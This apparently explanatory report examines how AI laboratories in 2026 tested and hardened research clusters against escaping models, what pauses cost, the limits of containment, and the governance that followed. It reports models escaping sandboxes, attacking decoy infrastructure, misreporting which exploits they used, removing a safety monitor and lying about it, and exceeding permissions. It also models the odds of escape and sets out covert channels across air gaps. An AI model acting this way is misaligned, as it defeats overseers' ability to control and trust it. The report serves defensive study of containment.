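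Attack tests can give a tighter bound on the escape rate than the same number of ordinary runs if the tester tries harder to escape than an ordinary workload would. Suppose one ordinary run in 100 attempts to escape, and its attempt is no better than a tester's. Three hundred attack runs without an escape then imply an upper bound of 0.01% per ordinary run, or one escape in 10,000. One attempt in 100 may be far too low an estimate for a hacking evaluation, since GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of OpenAI's decoy tests.

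The bound also applies only to the configuration the laboratory tested, and may not hold after the next change. A direct check for an open internet connection gives a better answer than any number of clean runs. It is more sensible to check directly anything that has a definite right setting, and to save statistical tests for flaws nobody knows how to look for.

### Testers that underperform

An attacking model's failure to cross a boundary is weak evidence that the boundary holds if the model did not try hard. Its safety training may lead it to refuse parts of the task, or it may give up early. It might also find a route and not report it, perhaps to use later. No public evidence shows that a model has done this in a containment test, but the output would look the same as if it had found nothing.

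Models' reports of their own success also need checking. In an early stage of a separate OpenAI project, agents claimed to have used 200 assigned flaws to gain full control of a Linux machine. Human reviewers found that in 20 of these cases the agents had used a different, unknown flaw, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). OpenAI tightened the rules of the task and added an independent check. The agents did gain control, so the problem was inaccurate reporting, not underperformance. But a laboratory that relied on their reports would have repaired the wrong flaw in those 20 cases.

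A laboratory can measure a tester's effort by planting known flaws in a copy of its cluster. If the tester finds only 10 of 20, its failure to find any other flaws is weak evidence that none exist. Finding all 20 is better, but planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, and a model used as the tester could report the planted flaws and deliberately withhold a real one.

A second tester, ideally from a different developer, makes it harder to hide a flaw because both testers would have to leave it out of their reports. Comparing the two reports also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain unreported. Suppose one tester finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second tester found 12 of the first's 20, or 60%, so its 15 flaws are probably about 60% of the total. That suggests there are 25 flaws, of which the two have found 23. The estimate assumes that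 the testers search independently, so it will be too low if similar training leads them to the same flaws.

### How capable the tester has to be

A weak model or a simple script can find an open internet connection, but it may miss unknown software flaws that a stronger model would find. *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-5.5-Cyber in June 2026 to find more than 24 flaws that give an ordinary Linux user full control of a machine. In mid-October, a newer model found 948. The two searches may have differed in method and budget, so the newer model may not explain the whole increase. But a laboratory that had tested its machines with the June model and repaired everything it found could still have had hundreds of flaws that the October model could find.

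Finding flaws doesn't immediately remove them, either. Ten days into the October project, Linux's maintainers had merged fixes for 61 of the 948. The tests used an ordinary desktop system, and a micro-VM or gVisor would put a barrier between a workload and many of these flaws. Still, the flaws are a good reason not to treat ordinary user permissions as a strong boundary against a model of this ability.

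A tester looking for unknown flaws should be at least as capable as the model it is helping to contain. For a laboratory's newest model, often the only tester that capable is the model itself, which is also the one the laboratory can least count on to cooperate. Anthropic accepts this and has its pre-release models try to escape the virtual machines that isolate them. An older model that the laboratory trusts more is a useful second tester. Giving it source code, control of a host and extra time can make up for some of its lower ability, because the newer model would have to gain these advantages for itself.

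OpenAI expects future models to find vulnerabilities that nobody knows about today. A containment test therefore goes out of date when a more capable model arrives, even if the cluster hasn't changed. This can also happen during a training run, because the model may learn to exploit weaknesses that it couldn't exploit earlier. A laboratory has to repeat the attack tests as the model improves and before giving it new tools.

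## What hardening costs and how far it can be relied on

Attack tests use a lot of computing power, and fixing the flaws they expose can halt research. OpenAI stopped part of its frontier work twice in 2026 to strengthen its security. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused development over safety.

### The training pauses

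Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run did not restart until 28 August, and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

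Many workloads stayed paused for more than two weeks. A significant number of those involving Astra or hacking tests were still paused in mid-August, because OpenAI would not restart them until it had moved them to its new environments. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either.

OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* also required action, because a model that reaches Critical capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if the company never plans to release it. The burden of this rule depends on how far the safeguards lag behind the model when it crosses the threshold.

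The second pause ran from 20 September, the day of the DNS escape, to 1 October. It was shorter but broader. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) quotes an OpenAI manager who said that the company had stopped all inference for its most capable models, so nobody could run them, let alone train them. OpenAI set no date for resuming. It first had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and then attack the system again. This is safer than setting a fixed date, which puts pressure on staff to declare the work finished.

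Together the pauses took up about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. Work that the first pause did not cover lost less time, while workloads that waited weeks for migration lost more. Monitoring also uses computing power after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference being monitored. A laboratory with a fixed supply of computing power would therefore use about a sixth of what it sets aside for monitored inference on the monitors.

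A laboratory that pauses alone may also fall behind its rivals. In News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, and complains that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable ones. Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, but TechCrunch reports that the company said the decision was independent of any security incident.

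### Anthropic's reassigned engineers

Much of the burden on Anthropic came earlier, as staff time diverted to a security effort that began in early April 2026. That effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, their work came to more than 37 engineer-years, though not all of it was on security.

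Hardening can delay other security work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that in May the company postponed the first phase of its research into extreme security measures from 15 May to 30 September. It wanted to use those resources for broader improvements that would bring benefits sooner.

Anthropic still paused some work after its April effort. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as well as outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. These pauses were narrower than OpenAI's, but they make Anthropic's earlier claim look too confident.

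### Slower work and workarounds

Most researchers will notice hardening as small delays. Installing a package used to take one command and a few seconds. Now, if the package is missing from the read-only snapshot, a researcher may have to request it, wait for a reviewer, and wait again for the next transfer into the cluster. If 1,000 researchers each lose 15 minutes a day this way, the laboratory loses 250 hours a day, equivalent to about 31 people working eight-hour days.

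Broken workflows can do more harm than slow ones because the fault may go unnoticed. Suppose an evaluation calls a web service that the laboratory has removed. If the agent gets an error and gives up, the model's score falls, and a researcher may conclude that the model has become worse. A laboratory that removes a service should therefore rerun a few old evaluations and compare the scores.

People under deadline pressure find ways around controls. A researcher might copy a key into a file to avoid requesting it again, ask for a broad role in case it becomes useful, or move a job to a cluster with looser rules. Each of these gives an intruder a route that the laboratory hasn't accounted for. An intruder needs only one such route, and if 1% of 1,000 researchers each add one in a given month, there are ten.

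Human reviewers can also weaken a control by wrongly dismissing its warnings. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged training environments in which a model might learn to cheat, but in some cases reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

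Agents may treat a control as an obstacle to their task. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* mentions an October disclosure that a GPT-6 Astra agent doing internal coding work removed a safety monitor and then lied about it.

The best way to keep people from working around controls is to make the approved route the easiest one. A researcher who has to wait two days for a harmless package will learn to avoid asking, so a laboratory can put common packages in the snapshot in advance. It can also give every exception an expiry date so that those made in an emergency do not become permanent. Frequent requests for the same exception usually mean that the rule needs changing.

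### What to do first

OpenAI applied its strictest requirements to Astra, its cyber models and all other cyber-related workloads, and it moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. Moving that research first makes sense because the safety of later training partly depends on it, so a long halt would be harmful. The research can still be risky, however, since some of it is designed to elicit misbehavior from models.

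In its roadmap, Anthropic gives priority to the weakest defenses. It argues that security depends on the weakest link, so a company has to get many small things right. Whether this is the best approach depends on how evenly the risk is spread.

Suppose an intruder has five independent routes out, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 41%. Closing one route reduces it to 34%, while halving the risk on all five reduces it to 23%, so broad improvement is better. But if one route has a 60% chance and the other four have 5% each, the overall chance is about 67%. Halving every risk reduces it to 37%, while closing the worst route reduces it to 19%.

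Research clusters probably resemble the second case at first, because one shared credential or package mirror can connect everything. A laboratory should find and close its few worst routes before starting on the long list of small repairs.

The quickest step is to stop the riskiest runs, which takes minutes and needs no new software. The next is to run a live test of whether each hacking evaluation, including those that partners run, can reach the internet. This also takes little work. Splitting the most widely held credentials takes longer, and removing shared services takes longer still, because every workload that uses a service needs a substitute. Physical separation comes last because it changes how everyone works.

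### The argument that containment cannot suffice

Even a laboratory that did all this might not be able to contain a sufficiently capable model. The argument is that every boundary is software, all software has unknown flaws, and a capable enough model will find such flaws and get out.

A laboratory can unplug the cable, which is the best objection to the claim that every boundary is software. In a talk reported in Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, cybersecurity entrepreneur Erik Vaughan points out that OpenAI's isolation in July was a setting on a shared cloud computer. He recommends data diodes, hardware that physically lets data flow in only one direction, for systems such as power grids. The US nuclear regulator already requires either a data diode or full disconnection for reactor safety systems.

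OpenAI researcher Noam Brown doubts that even physical disconnection would suffice, because disconnected computers can in principle signal to each other through heat. In *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He's Right*, Dellinger (2026) accepts the physics but thinks more immediate threats deserve attention first, which seems right. A heat signal needs a receiver nearby, so it might let two agents in one building coordinate, but it would not connect either to the internet unless the receiving machine had a connection.

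The staffing cost that Adler described is a more serious obstacle. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, by which time it thought powerful AI might exist. By October it had built prototype environments, without the matching physical security, to measure how much productivity its researchers would lose. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. So the premise is false in principle but close to true of the clusters that laboratories run today.

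Removing services is the best answer to the claim that all software has unknown flaws, because a removed service has none to exploit. However, OpenAI's red team found flaws in almost every service that the company had to keep. Removal reduces the number of programs an intruder can attack, but no laboratory has yet shown that it can reduce that number to zero.

There is strong evidence that capable models find flaws, but defenders can use the same models. Greg Brockman said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that tools built around OpenAI's cyber models had secured the company "far beyond what we could have unassisted". He has an interest in saying so, since OpenAI sells such models. Still, a laboratory's own testers have source code and time that an escaping model lacks, although this advantage shrinks as models become more capable.

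An intruder who finds a flaw must still get through every layer before someone stops the run. Suppose there are three layers, each of which takes a model two hours to cross on average, and monitors and staff stop an attack after one hour on average. If the chance of crossing a layer and the chance of being stopped both stay constant from minute to minute, the model has a 1/3 chance of crossing each layer it reaches before being stopped. Its chance of crossing all three is (1/3)³, or about 4%.

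If a better model crosses each layer ten times faster, its chance of getting through each one rises to 5/6, and its chance of getting out rises to about 58%. Bringing that chance back to 4% would require the defence to respond ten times faster too, in an average of six minutes instead of an hour.

Human review limits how quickly a run can be paused. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the run. An automatic pause is much faster, but each false alarm then interrupts research.

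These objections weaken the argument but do not defeat it. It is persuasive about the long run, because a laboratory cannot show that its boundary will hold against every future model. However, it does not establish when a model will be "capable enough" to escape, which could be next year or never. In the meantime, containment can prevent many escapes and shorten others. The argument is a good reason not to make containment the only safeguard.

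### Whether the fundamentals suffice

Vaughan is more optimistic about containment. He considers limiting what models can reach an engineering problem with a known method, whereas making them trustworthy is a research problem with no deadline for a solution. He sees the failures of 2026 as security lapses and thinks laboratories need to properly apply the methods they already know. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the summer's disclosures provoked fierce criticism of AI companies' security practices.

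Much of the record supports the critics. A credential shared by a thousand workloads, an internet connection left open and a misconfigured resolver are all familiar mistakes. In June, OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alert led them to the agents' intrusion. Stopping the run would not have required any advance in alignment research.

But OpenAI's agents also used several previously unknown flaws and got around a fix within two days. Vaughan himself says that networks have lost the protection they had when finding the one badly configured machine took a skilled person weeks. He also wants to ban AI from inside isolated networks, because disconnection protects against an outside AI but not against one that the owner runs. A research cluster cannot follow that rule because its purpose is to run AI, so his approach is more convincing for a water company than for a laboratory.

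### Alignment and monitoring as further layers

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that containment has to be combined with monitoring and with alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. OpenAI concluded in November that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment after release, when the model has wider access. In September it wrote that its monitors "cannot replace good alignment" as capabilities increase.

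Anthropic attributes its July incidents to poor operational security and two faults in its models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model may have explained away evidence that the systems were real. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

An experiment by Anthropic supports the idea that training can produce such faults. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack the surrounding infrastructure. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. But another language model simulated the result of every action, so the experiment measured willingness to attack more than ability to succeed.

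OpenAI's decoy test gives more direct evidence that a laboratory can reduce such attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the decoys in 56% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The usual safeguards monitored the runs but did not intervene, and Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In a separate test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer's refusal to allow an action.

The difference between a model that attempts to escape in 56% of runs and one that never does would matter a lot in a real cluster. If one in 100 escape attempts succeeds, a model with the 56% rate would get out about 56 times in 10,000 runs, compared with about once for a model that tries in 1% of runs.

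OpenAI's announcement gave percentages but not the number of tests, so it is unclear how low Astra's true rate is. If Astra made no attempts in 100 independent tests, the 95% upper bound would be about 3%, or 300 attempts in 10,000 runs. OpenAI had also designed the test around an incident it already knew about, and had concentrated on training Astra to respect security restrictions. A model may respect restrictions more reliably in situations that resemble its training than in new ones. It may also recognise that it is being tested, and OpenAI now recommends that developers track this.

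The October disclosure about the disabled monitor is a further warning because it involved the model with the perfect score. Good behaviour can also decline from one version to the next. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its permissions. OpenAI cancelled the model's release. The decoy test is therefore good evidence that training can reduce escape attempts, but it gives a laboratory little reason to relax its boundaries for the next model.

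### Slowing development until defences catch up

If capability improves faster than all three safeguards, a laboratory can slow down. After the summer's incidents, people across the industry signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, though Axios noted at the time that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where safety takes priority over speed when they conflict, from pacing across the industry, for which it wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible. As a modest start, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic release no new model at its top levels until the end of 2026 unless a rival released an upgrade or caught up.

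On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor the model. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

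The events of September are a good argument for going slower. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after weeks of hardening, and one of its models escaped 23 days later. Kahn concluded that the August improvements had not been enough. During the pause that followed, OpenAI's testers found many weaknesses that the earlier work had missed.

A pause at one laboratory stops its own models from attacking its cluster, but it does not stop criminals from using other developers' models. OpenAI expects many of those models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. A pause may also delay the models that defenders want for finding flaws. These are better reasons for coordinating a slowdown than for rejecting one, since a laboratory can control the danger from its own unfinished models.

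### Security levels, safety cases and legal duties

Outsiders need a standard if they are to judge a laboratory's security without relying on its word. In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, proposed five security levels for model weights. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. A laboratory can use the scale to decide which attackers to prepare for, but the scale is about theft of weights. A laboratory could guard its weights well on separate servers and still let an agent's sandbox reach the internet.

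A safety case can cover both dangers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used these structured arguments. For a research cluster, the main claim might be that no hacking evaluation will lead to unauthorized internet access. The laboratory would have to list the possible routes to that access, give evidence that each is closed, and state what would make it withdraw the claim.

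On 29 September OpenAI proposed safety cases for reinforcement learning, built on alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for red-teaming every service a model could reach during training. They also recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them and pausing a run automatically after a serious alert. They do not cover the use of models inside the company or after release. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

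A safety case is unreliable if its list of routes is incomplete. One written in early September could have described OpenAI's two layers of network control accurately and still overlooked the resolver. A safety case's reliability also depends on who judges it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. An outside reviewer with access to the running system would be more likely to notice what the designers had taken for granted.

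Existing law covers research clusters only partly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act. The risk processes it describes apply to covered models that OpenAI has released. They apply to internal use only in some cases, when the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. They may therefore cover an escape like July's, but may not cover the ordinary security of a training cluster.

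Companies have asked for more regulation. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside laboratories, including who pays them and what they may see.
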